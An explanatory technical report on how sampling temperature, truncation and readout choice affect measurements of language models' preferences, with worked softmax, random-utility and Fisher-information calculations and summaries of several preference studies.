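# How sampling temperature and likelihood biases affect preference measurement in language models

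## What is being measured when a language model is asked to choose?

Measuring a language model's preferences means trying to find out which options it tends to pick: which of two tasks, which state of the world, or which answer to a survey question. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, give several reasons to do this: a model that favours some tasks may work less hard on others, its preferences may clash with those of its users, and they may bear on whether its welfare matters. Researchers usually give the model a choice and record its answer, as a pollster would with a person.

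A language model produces a probability distribution over pieces of text, and a researcher has to decide how to derive a choice from it. Different methods can give different results for the same model and question. Some of what affects the result, such as the randomness of the sampling or the wording of the replies, has nothing to do with the options.

### From logits to answers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again for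 the next token.

Take a prompt that offers a model two tasks and asks which it would rather do. Option A is to write a short poem about a lighthouse; option B is to put a list of fifty names in alphabetical order. The numbers in this example are illustrative arithmetic, not findings. Suppose that only three tokens have any real chance of opening the reply: "B", "A" and "The". The network first gives each a raw score, its logit: 1.2 for "B", 1.0 for "A" and 0.7 for "The". The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

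p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the user sets. At T = 1 the model's distribution is unchanged, with 41.2% for "B", 33.8% for "A" and 25.0% for "The". Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues explain in their lecture notes *Text Generation* (2024) that a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and moves probability towards likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and moves probability towards unlikely ones. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

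Two other quantities come up constantly. The log-odds of one option against another are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, in units called nats. For "B" against "A" at T = 1 they are 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 nats; the third token drops out, because both probabilities have the same denominator. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) ln p(i)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain. For three tokens, it reaches its maximum of 1.10 nats when all are equally likely. The first token of the example has an entropy of 1.08 nats, so its three options are almost equally likely.

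If the reply opens with "The", it has further to go. Suppose the next token is then "poem" with probability 0.9 and "list" with probability 0.1, an entropy of only 0.33 nats. The chain rule gives the probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

"The poem" therefore has a probability of 0.250 × 0.9 = 0.225. If every reply stops there, the model has four possible answers. In practice, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities, since the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to represent accurately.

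| Full answer | Task it picks | Probability at T = 1 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| "B" | sorting the names | 41.2% |
| "A" | writing the poem | 33.8% |
| "The poem" | writing the poem | 22.5% |
| "The list" | sorting the names | 2.5% |

### The probability of a choice

The model picks the poem more often than the sorting, even though the most likely single answer in the table is "B", which picks the sorting. The two answers that pick the poem, "A" and "The poem", have a combined probability of 56.3%, against 43.7% for the two that pick the sorting.

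Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, call this sum the action likelihood. For an action a and a question x they define it as

P(a | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every string s in c(a)

where c(a) is the set of all token sequences that express a choice of a. It is the natural target for anyone who wants to know what a model chooses and doesn't care how it phrases the choice. A strong leaning can be spread over hundreds of phrasings, each with a probability below 1%, while the opposite choice has one stock phrase that beats any of them taken singly. Greedy decoding runs into the same problem. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), the researchers warn that it approximates the most probable sequence, which may not be a typical response, because the probability lies scattered across similar sequences.

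Entropy also changes when one counts choices instead of strings. The four answers in the table have a joint entropy of 1.16 nats, while the two choices have an entropy of 0.685 nats, just under the maximum of 0.693 for two options. The difference is uncertainty about wording. Scherrer and colleagues use the entropy of the choices, which they call action entropy.

Summing over all possible free-form replies is infeasible because their number grows exponentially with length, and token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. Scherrer and colleagues therefore estimated the sum by sampling M replies at T = 1, mapping each reply to an action with a fixed set of rules, and calculating the share of replies mapped to each action. At any other temperature, the replies would follow a different distribution from the one in the definition. They did this for 28 models, with ten samples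 per question form for 680 moral dilemmas without an obvious answer and five for 687 easy ones.

Their procedure differs from the definition in two ways. Under the definition, a refusal counts toward neither action, so the two probabilities add up to less than 100%. The researchers instead dropped invalid replies, and they entered 0.5 when a model gave no valid reply to one form of a question. A figure of 50% can therefore come from a model that was evenly divided or from one that never gave a valid answer. They also averaged over six forms of each question (three templates, each with the actions in two orders) and called the result the marginal action likelihood. They chose to weight the forms equally and note that other weights could lead to other inferences.

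In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) applied this measure to 22 models and 302 of the harder dilemmas, with 60 samples for each. Scherrer and colleagues had found most models uncertain on such cases, but 19 of these 22 leaned towards the action that keeps the moral rule, and newer releases from most providers leaned further that way.

### Three readouts

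A readout is a way of extracting the choice. Researchers use three, and the running example gives a different figure under each.

In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how often it chooses each task. This needs only the model's text output, so it works on any model. With enough samples and a correct mapping from replies to tasks, the share of replies choosing the poem approaches 56.3%, the action likelihood. With ten samples, the share can only be a multiple of 10%, so a single batch gives a rough estimate.

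Reading label probabilities takes less compute than repeated sampling and has no sampling noise. The researcher gives each option a label, runs the model once, looks up each label's probability as the next token and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. Some prompts make the label more likely to come first. Jurafsky and Martin show one that offers the choices (P) and (N) and ends with an open parenthesis, so a letter almost has to follow. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) treats the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" as answers on an agreement scale, and uses ten samples at T = 1 instead for models whose probabilities are not available.

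That substitution treats the two readouts as measuring the same thing. They often nearly do. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities may be a good approximation to how often each answer would appear over many identical queries, but it also warns that the first token may be a preliminary comment and not the answer. This happens in the running example. Rescaling "A" and "B" alone reverses the measured preference, giving the poem 45.0%, because the readout discards every reply that opens with "The", and nine in ten of those pick the poem.

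Researchers have partial remedies. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) summed the probabilities of all tokens that map to "yes" and those that map to "no", and discarded openings such as the "As" of "As an AI model I cannot". This is the action likelihood calculated from the first token alone. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) also added up the probabilities of tokens that stand for the same option. They also tried restricting the vocabulary to valid answers or placing "My answer is" before the point where they read the probabilities.

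Ahnert and colleagues also measured how the readout method affects the consistency of a model's answers. They generated 32 million simulated survey responses with ten open-weight models and checked whether answers stayed the same when the options were given as full text or letters, and in original or reversed order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, models of 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 when the researchers read first-token probabilities, 0.53 when they restricted the first token to valid answers, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. The models were predicting the answers of human respondents, so these figures do not describe the models' own preferences, but measuring those preferences involves the same step of turning a model's output into a choice.

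The third readout scores full answers. The researcher writes one reply per option and uses the chain rule to calculate the likelihood of each. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) scored each possible answer to a survey question this way and then normalised across the set, which produced a distribution without the model generating anything. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 models the reply "The answer would be" followed by each of five option numbers, and summed the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens. The opening words are identical in all five replies, so they contribute the same amount to each sum, and only the option number makes the sums differ.

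The readout is more sensitive to wording when the replies share less of it. If the researcher in the running example scores "The poem" against "The list", the comparison is 22.5 to 2.5, and the poem gets 90%. Scoring "A" against "B" would have given it 45%. Each choice's score depends on the one string that the researcher happened to write for it, and longer strings tend to score lower because every extra token multiplies the probability by another factor that cannot exceed one.

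So the same model, prompt and temperature can give the poem a share of 56%, 45% or 90%, and all three figures are calculated correctly. Only the 56% figure estimates how often the model picks the poem.

### From choices to utilities

A model's choice between two options reveals little about its preferences in general, so many researchers place all their options on a common scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out a design that several later studies have copied. They wrote 500 short outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed a model two at a time, asking which it would prefer and telling it to reply only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each prompt ten times at T = 1. They also swapped the order of the options and pooled the counts, so that a model that always replies "A" is recorded as choosing each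 option half the time.

They then fitted a Thurstone model, which takes its name from the psychologist who proposed it in 1927 for human comparisons. It treats the utility of an outcome as a fresh random draw each time the question comes up, from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The model picks x over y whenever the draw for x is higher, which happens with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

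where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Equal means give 50%. If the two variances sum to 1, a gap of 0.16 between the means reproduces the 56% of the running example, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%. Fitting means searching for the values of μ and σ² that best match all the observed shares at once.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and querying them all would be expensive. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the model to a random selection of pairs, then added pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated means and had appeared in few comparisons, refitting after each batch. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, had only 144 teaching scenarios and could test all 10,296 pairs. Each pair was tested ten times, five in each order, for a total of 102,960 queries to GPT-5.1 at T = 1.

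Mazeika and colleagues tested coherence by measuring how accurately the fitted scale predicts the choices. Accuracy rose with model size, and circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1% in the largest models, which is evidence of order in the choices. But they computed accuracy after rounding each share to a verdict for one side, so the score measures whether the scale gets the direction of a preference right, not its strength. Strength is harder to measure because the fitted utilities have no unit apart from the randomness of the choices. Anything that makes the choices more consistent will widen the fitted gaps, even if it has nothing to do with the options. Mazeika and colleagues did vary the temperature, and reported that the fitted means stayed highly correlated.

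Wang and colleagues used the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, so the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice. They added a term for bias toward the first or second position and converted the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 600-point lead means winning 97% of the time.

Both models assume that a single ranking produces the choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used forced choices between every pair of items in four collections, which included city populations, jokes and the victims in moral dilemmas. It found that several rankings predict a language model's preferences better than one does. If a language model switches between rankings, a single utility for each item may be an average that describes none of them.

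### What "preference" means

In this report, "preference" means only a systematic tendency to choose one option over another. Wang and colleagues use the word in much the same way, to set aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Scherrer and colleagues likewise leave open whether language models have agency. Mazeika and colleagues go further and argue that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense". A reader can accept their choice data without accepting this claim, and the mathematics of readouts and temperatures does not depend on it.

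A habit of replying "A" whatever A stands for doesn't count as a systematic preference between tasks. It is also unclear whether picking a label amounts to choosing a task. Wang and colleagues think that most earlier studies, including Utility Engineering, recorded stated preferences, in which the model faces no consequences. In their own study, the models had to do the tasks they picked.

A measured preference belongs to a model under a particular prompt, and a different prompt may well bring out a different preference. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to a model's pairwise task choices, then did the same after instructing the model to play other characters. The utilities of an "evil" character correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the default assistant, though both came from the same network.

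## What does temperature do to a choice made in one token?

When a model answers with a single label, the whole choice comes from one softmax, and the effect of temperature is easy to derive. For two labels A and B with logits z(A) and z(B), the shared denominator cancels just as it did at T = 1, which leaves

ln( p(A) / p(B) ) = ( z(A) − z(B) ) / T

The log-odds between two labels equal the gap between their logits divided by the temperature. In the running example, the logit for "B" is 0.2 nats higher than the logit for "A", so at T = 1 the model picks "B" in 55% of the replies that consist of one of those labels. At T = 0.1, the same model has log-odds of 2 nats and picks "B" in 88% of them. Someone who saw only the 88% could not tell whether it came from a gap of 0.2 nats sampled at T = 0.1 or a gap of 2 nats sampled at T = 1.

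Default temperatures differ enough to change the measured strength of a preference. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists several settings as of July 2026: 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces, 0.8 for llama.cpp (a program for running open-weight models), 0.6 in the settings file of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.15 as Mistral's suggestion for its instruct models. If two options differ by 2 nats, a model would choose the favored one 88%, 92%, 97% and almost 100% of the time at these temperatures, respectively.

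If the temperature T is known, multiplying the observed log-odds by T corrects for it. Suppose a label wins 73% of valid answers at T = 2. Its log-odds are 1 nat, so the logit gap is 2 nats and the share at T = 1 would be 88%. This doesn't require the logits, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising gives the same result as dividing the logits by T, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

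### When the order of options survives

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest. If A leads B at one temperature, it leads at every other, and only the apparent strength of the preference varies. Mattei and Loureiro also prove a converse: of all adjustments that are linear in the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the top option. For a single-token choice they show that entropy changes with the inverse temperature b = 1/T at the rate

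dH/db = −b × Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits under the rescaled distribution. A variance cannot be negative, so a higher temperature never lowers the entropy. (For answers of several tokens it sometimes does.)

These guarantees cover individual tokens after one prompt, but several tokens may express the same choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios labelled A and B. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, they found seven tokens that read as "A" and eight that read as "B", ignoring spaces and capitals, and they added up the probabilities for each label. Temperature can change which label has the larger total. For example, if three tokens for A each have a logit of 1 and a single token for B has a logit of 2, the model picks A 52% of the time at T = 1 but only 29% at T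 = 0.5, even though the order of the four tokens stays the same.

Averaging over prompts has a similar effect. Mattei and Loureiro warn that the average share of each option over many inputs may respond to temperature in unexpected ways. Suppose a researcher words a question in three ways and the gaps in favour of A are +5, −1 and −1 nats. A's average share is 41% at T = 0.5, 51% at T = 1 and 56% at T = 2. It approaches one third near T = 0, because the model then almost always picks the option with the higher probability, which is A for only one of the three wordings. So if a reported preference is an average over prompts, temperature can reverse it without contradicting the formula.

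### Utility plus noise

The Thurstone model, with its fresh random draw of utility for every choice, belongs to a family that economists call random utility models. Buchanan and Foster show that softmax sampling is exactly equivalent to another member of the family. For each token i in the vocabulary, let

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

Here uᵢ is the token's logit, τ is the temperature, and εᵢ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−ε)). Adding τεᵢ to each logit and outputting the token with the highest total gives each token the same probability as ordinary sampling at temperature τ.

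The proof is short. Token i wins if, for every rival j, the shock εⱼ is smaller than (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ + εᵢ. For a given value of εᵢ, the probability of this is a product of Gumbel distribution functions, one per rival, because the shocks are independent. One then has to average over all values of εᵢ. Since the product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, the substitution t = exp(−εᵢ) reduces the average to

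P(i) = ∫ exp(−Kt) dt from 0 to ∞ = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp( (uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ )

and 1/K is the softmax probability of token i.

In this reading, temperature changes the amount of noise but not the utilities. The reading also affects whether to fit utilities with the Thurstone or the Bradley–Terry model. The difference between two Gumbel shocks has a logistic distribution, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives the Bradley–Terry model from this. So for a single-token choice with one fixed prompt, Bradley–Terry gives the exact curve for choice probabilities, while Thurstone approximates it because it assumes normal shocks.

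The equivalence follows from the softmax function and would also hold for a model choosing the next word of a recipe, so it cannot show that the logits are utilities in any richer sense. Buchanan and Foster treat that as an empirical question and test, for instance, whether choices are transitive and whether they stay the same when the order and number of options change.

The noise in a random utility model can come from sources other than sampling. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fitted a logit model to choices made at temperature 0, where the Gumbel term from sampling disappears. The logit model's random term instead represents unobserved differences between dilemmas. The size of the fitted utilities therefore depends on how well the listed attributes explain the choices, and it isn't comparable with the size of utilities estimated from repeated draws at T =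 1.

### What sampled choices can identify

To get from logits to utilities, Buchanan and Foster assume that

uᵢ = κVᵢ + ζ

where Vᵢ is the option's utility, κ is the number of nats that one unit of utility is worth, and ζ is a constant for the prompt, which cancels in comparisons. The log-odds of A against B are then (κ/τ)(V(A) − V(B)). Sampled choices reveal only the ratio κ/τ. Doubling both numbers leaves every choice probability as it was, so no quantity of samples can separate a model with large utility gaps at a high temperature from one with small gaps at a low temperature.

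In their experiment each portfolio has an expected return μ and a standard deviation s, both in percent, and its utility is

V = μ − βR, where R = μ² + s²

A positive β means the model is risk-averse. They estimate β and κ in two ways, depending on what they can observe.

For seven open-weight models they read the label logits directly. One run of the model per menu is enough. They presented each menu in both orders to remove any advantage of position, then regressed the logit gap on the differences in μ and R:

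u(A) − u(B) = θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR

The estimates are κ = θ₁ and β = −θ₂/θ₁. Temperature does not affect either estimate, because the software applies it only after the model has produced its logits.

For five proprietary models they had to work from sampled choices, with 20 draws for each of 400 menus in each order. They fitted a logistic curve to the counts by maximum likelihood:

ln( p(A) / p(B) ) = γ₁Δμ + γ₂ΔR

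In this model, γ₁ = κ/τ and γ₂ = −κβ/τ. Buchanan and Foster recover κ by multiplying γ₁ by the temperature, which they held at 1. They calculate β as −γ₂/γ₁, so the temperature cancels. A researcher who doesn't know the temperature can therefore learn how a model trades return against risk, but not how many nats correspond to a unit of utility. Buchanan and Foster suggest repeating the sampling at another fixed temperature to check whether β stays the same while γ₁ changes in proportion to 1/τ.

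Logits are the same on every run, so any scatter around the regression line means that the quadratic utility function describes the model imperfectly. The function explained 89% to 98% of the variation. Estimates from sampled choices have this error too, plus random sampling error.

In their results, κ differs about ninefold between two models with almost the same risk aversion (β). Gemma 4 31B has a β of 0.0045 and a κ of 1.48, while Llama 3.1 70B has a β of 0.0048 and a κ of 0.16. Suppose each model chooses between a portfolio returning 12% with a standard deviation of 20% and one returning 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. For both models, the first portfolio's utility is higher by about 5 units. By the fitted equations, the gap is 7.6 nats for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama, so at T = 1 Gemma would pick the first portfolio more than 99.9% of the time and Llama 69%. At T = 9, Gemma's valid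 answers would split about 70 to 30, close to Llama's split at T = 1. The choice shares at T = 1 therefore don't show that Gemma puts more weight on return.

Correcting for temperature requires knowing the temperature the provider actually used, which has become harder. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting. Someone who asks for T = 2, gets T = 1 without noticing and then multiplies the log-odds by 2 will turn a true 88% into 98%. An error message is safer. The documentation of LiteLLM, a similar tool, states that Claude Fable 5.1 returns one for any temperature other than the default, and a user in the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum quotes one from gpt-5-mini, which accepts only T = 1. However, another post on that forum,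 in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that more of OpenAI's reasoning models now accept a temperature when the user sets reasoning effort to "none".

Token probabilities are often unavailable for the same models. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support them, although one user got some from GPT-5.1. Where both restrictions apply, researchers can only sample choices at the provider's temperature.

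### The two limits and the completeness index

As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and the log-odds between any two tokens with different logits grow without bound. The choices then show which option the model ranks first but not by how much, since the model picks the top option 100% of the time whether the gap is 0.01 nats or 10. If the top token isn't one of the labels (it might be an asterisk that starts bold text), the model never gives a valid answer.

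As T grows, all the gaps between the scaled logits shrink towards zero, and the softmax approaches an equal chance for every token in the vocabulary. Among valid answers, the split between A and B approaches 50/50, but most of the probability goes to other tokens.

Buchanan and Foster measure this with a completeness index, the total probability of the labels on the menu:

C(x, τ) = Σ P(i | x, τ), summed over every label i on the menu

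An index of 1 would mean that the model always gives a valid answer. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the index can't quite reach 1 at any positive temperature unless the researcher blocks every token that isn't a valid answer. When Buchanan and Foster could only sample responses, they used the share that their program could read as a valid label.

At T = 1, with a prompt ending in "I choose Option", the index was above 0.99 for most of the twelve models. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.97, Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.96, Llama 3.1 8B 0.90 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.76. Even at this temperature, nearly a quarter of Llama 3.1 70B's probability lies outside the menu. The log-odds between A and B exclude that probability, as they excluded "The" in the running example.

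Valid answers can quickly become rare as temperature rises. Suppose the two labels have logits of 20 and 18, and 100,000 other tokens each have a logit of 0. At T = 1, the first label beats the second in 88% of valid answers, and more than 99.9% of all output is valid. At T = 2, the first label wins 73% of valid answers, but only 23% of the output is valid. At T = 5, it wins 60%, and only 0.09% of the output is valid. A researcher would then need about 11,000 samples to collect ten valid answers.

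The decline is this steep because there are 100,000 other tokens. Each has a weight of exp(0) = 1 at any temperature, so together they have the same weight as a single token with a scaled logit of ln(100,000), or 11.5. The first label's scaled logit is 20/T, which drops below 11.5 at about T = 1.7. By T = 1.8, more than half the output is invalid.

In real vocabularies, some wrong tokens are much more likely than others, but usable answers still become scarce as temperature rises. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models on questions with one correct answer. When T rose from 0.7 to 1.3 on a ten-option multiple-choice test, the share of replies that ran to the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points in six models and changed by at most 11 points in the other seven. The share of readable but wrong answers did not rise in the six. The replies were hundreds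 of tokens long and had many chances to go wrong, so a one-token answer should remain usable at somewhat higher temperatures.

### Truncation

Many programs discard unlikely tokens before they draw one, which changes the high-temperature limit. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Whatever the rule, a very high temperature gives each remaining token an equal chance.

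Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because temperature does not change their ranking. With k = 40 in the example above, it always keeps the two labels and 38 other tokens, and the share of valid answers cannot fall below 2 in 40.

For top-p, the order of operations matters. If the program applies temperature first, top-p works on a flatter distribution and needs more tokens to reach p. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) notes that if the program truncates first, the set of kept tokens does not depend on temperature, which then only shifts probability among them. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that the widely used programs Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies it last.

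The table gives the share of output that is a valid label in the illustrative case.

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-k, k = 40 | Top-p 0.9, temperature first | Top-p 0.9, truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | >99.9% | >99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 23% | 99.9% | 26% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 71% | 0.10% | 100% |
| Limit as T grows | 0.002% | 5% | 0.002% | 100% |

If temperature is applied before top-p, top-p is almost useless at T = 2, because it has to keep about 87,000 of the other tokens to reach 90% of the probability. Roush and colleagues measured this effect in ten models writing long texts, where the median top-p set at p = 0.9 grew from 2 tokens at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2. They also tested min-p, a related rule that keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. When they chose the set at T = 1 and applied temperature afterwards, min-p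 preserved the quality of the writing up to T = 3. Top-p recovered only partly, because on uncertain steps its set includes many poor tokens even at T = 1.

Some rules avoid the problem by comparing logits with one another. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) measures each drop between neighbouring logits relative to the full range of logits, weights it by rank, and places the cut-off at the largest weighted drop. Temperature divides the drops and the range by the same number, so the cut-off doesn't move.

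Truncation also distorts choices at ordinary temperatures, where hardly any answers are invalid. With top-p at 0.9, a label that reaches 90% of the probability is the only one left, and the program records a unanimous choice. In the illustrative case, this happens at any temperature below 0.91 if temperature is applied before truncation. At T = 0.7, the first label should win 95% of the time but wins every time. If truncation is applied first, both labels stay in the set and the share is the correct 95%. But if one label already has 90% at T = 1, truncating first removes the other label at every temperature. Multiplying the log-odds by T can't correct a unanimous choice in either order, because its log-odds are infinite.

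La Rosa found that changing the sequence moved accuracy by no more than 4 points at T = 0.7 and T = 1, but accuracy on questions with a right answer does not reliably show how choice shares behave. The same paper lists llama.cpp's defaults as top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. A user who sets only the temperature in llama.cpp will therefore record any preference stronger than about 19 to 1 as unanimous.

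Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1, which turns it off, because truncation would break the equivalence with the random utility model. Researchers who have the logits can calculate the effect of each setting without sampling. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, computed results for 29 combinations of temperature and truncation from the stored logits of a single run. For numbers of several tokens, it did this by rescaling at every position. It treated T = 1 without truncation as the model's own distribution.

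## Which temperature makes sampled choices most informative?

A researcher who can only sample a model's choices has to estimate the logit gap between two options from how often the model picks each one. Near T = 0 the choices are unanimous, and at very high temperatures they split evenly. Neither result shows how large the gap is, so the most informative temperature lies in between, at a point that depends on the size of the gap.

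### The information in one choice

Let D be the logit gap in favour of the preferred option, in nats, and suppose that every reply is one of two single-token labels. Since the log-odds are D/T, the model picks the preferred option with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/T))

Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to a small change in the unknown quantity, here D. Record a choice as y = 1 if the model picks the preferred option and y = 0 if it doesn't. The log-likelihood of that choice is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to D is (y − p)/T. The Fisher information is the average of the square of this derivative. Since the average of (y − p)² is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), each choice carries

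I(D) = p(1 − p) / T²

The information a choice gives about D, p(1 − p)/T², vanishes at both extremes of temperature. As T approaches zero, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like exp(−D/T), much faster than 1/T² grows. As T increases, p(1 − p) rises toward its maximum of ¼, but 1/T² falls to zero, so the answers vary almost as much as they can while hardly any of the variation depends on D.

To find the peak, write u for D/T. The information becomes u²p(1 − p)/D², and setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

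u(2p − 1) = 2

The solution is u = 2.40, so the best temperature is T = D/2.4. At that temperature, the model picks the preferred option 92% of the time, whatever the gap. The best temperature is 0.083 for the gap of 0.2 nats between "B" and "A" in the running example, and 2.1 for a gap of 5 nats.

With n independent samples, the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately 1/√(nI). At the best temperature, dividing this by D gives a relative error of

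1.51 / √n

or 48% for ten samples and 15% for a hundred. These are the best figures that sampling two labels can offer. At T = 1 the running example needs about 4,500 samples to reach a 15% error, compared with about 100 at T = 0.083.

Even the 48% is optimistic, because the formula is an approximation for large samples. At the best temperature, ten samples all agree 42% of the time, and the best-fitting estimate of the gap is then infinite. A hundred samples almost never all agree, so the approximation is reasonable.

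Statisticians have studied the same problem in experiments that give subjects doses of a drug or poison and record whether each one responds. Here the log-odds are D × (1/T), which is a logistic regression with slope D and a "dose" of 1/T. According to *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020), the best design for a logistic regression with one unknown parameter puts half the observations at each of two symmetric points, whose position depends on the parameter's true value. One of these points would be a negative temperature, but both give the same information, so all the samples can be taken at the positive one.

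The better-known result is for estimating both a slope and an intercept. For that case, *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) places half the trials where the success rate is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%, and suggests keeping success rates between 15% and 85% as a general guide. The 92% derived above falls outside that range because temperature sampling has no intercept to estimate. The two labels are always equally likely at 1/T = 0, so one point on the curve is already known and the samples can be taken at more extreme probabilities.

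Choices near 50/50 are useful to a researcher who varies the options to find where a model is indifferent. They tell a researcher who varies the temperature to measure a fixed gap little, even though they are the least predictable choices. Stocking's *Specifying Optimum Examinees for Item Parameter Estimation in Item Response Theory* examines a similar problem in testing, namely which test takers reveal most about an exam question. In two of the three logistic models considered, those who reveal most about the question's difficulty reveal little about how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

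### Unanimous answers

The Utility Engineering study takes ten samples at T = 1. If one option leads by 3 nats, each sample picks it with probability 95.3%, and all ten do so 62% of the time. If it leads by 5 nats, those figures are 99.3% and 94%. A unanimous batch is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the larger gap, so it barely distinguishes the two, even though the odds in favour of the preferred option are about 20 to 1 at 3 nats and 148 to 1 at 5 nats.

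A common way to avoid an infinite estimate is to add 0.5 to each option's count. If all ten samples choose the same option, the estimate is then ln(10.5/0.5), or 3.0 nats, whether the true gap is 3, 5 or 50 nats. The estimate therefore reflects the number of samples more than the strength of the preference.

Raising the temperature helps here because the model picks the less preferred option often enough to show the size of the gap. At T = 2, the batch is unanimous 13% of the time for a gap of 3 nats and 45% for a gap of 5. In a hundred samples, the model would choose the less preferred option about 18 times for the 3-nat gap and 8 times for the 5-nat gap, compared with 5 times and once at T = 1.

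### Comparisons with very different gaps

Researchers usually measure more than one gap. For each gap, the next table shows the information per choice at three temperatures, as a share of the information per choice at the best temperature for that gap. The figures are illustrative calculations that assume every answer is valid.

| Gap (nats) | Share won at T = 1 | Best temperature | Information at T = 0.25 | At T = 1 | At T = 4 |
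|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.083 | 31% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.42 | 64% | 45% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 1.25 | 0.2% | 93% | 28% |
| 10 | >99.9% | 4.2 | ~0% | 1.0% | ~100% |

No single temperature works well for all gaps. At T = 1, the information is at least half the maximum only for gaps of about 1.1 to 4.5 nats, where the preferred option wins between 75% and 99% of the time. At any other temperature, the top of the range is still only about four times the bottom. A set of comparisons that includes both near-ties and obvious choices will have gaps well outside this range.

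Choosing the right temperature for each comparison requires knowing the gap, which the experiment is supposed to measure. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006), in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, call this the design dependence problem and regard it as largely unsolved in general. A bad guess can greatly increase the number of trials needed. For the two-parameter case, Atkinson and Woods calculated a design's efficiency when the true slope differs from the assumed one. If the true slope is four times the assumed value, the efficiency is 5.72%, so the design needs about 17 times as many trials as the best design. If the true slope is a quarter of the assumed value, the efficiency is 41.52%.

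The same asymmetry is stronger with a single temperature. If the gap is four times larger than expected, the choices provide 1.4% of the attainable information, compared with 19% if it is four times smaller. So when in doubt, it is better to set the temperature too high than too low, as long as the model still gives valid answers.

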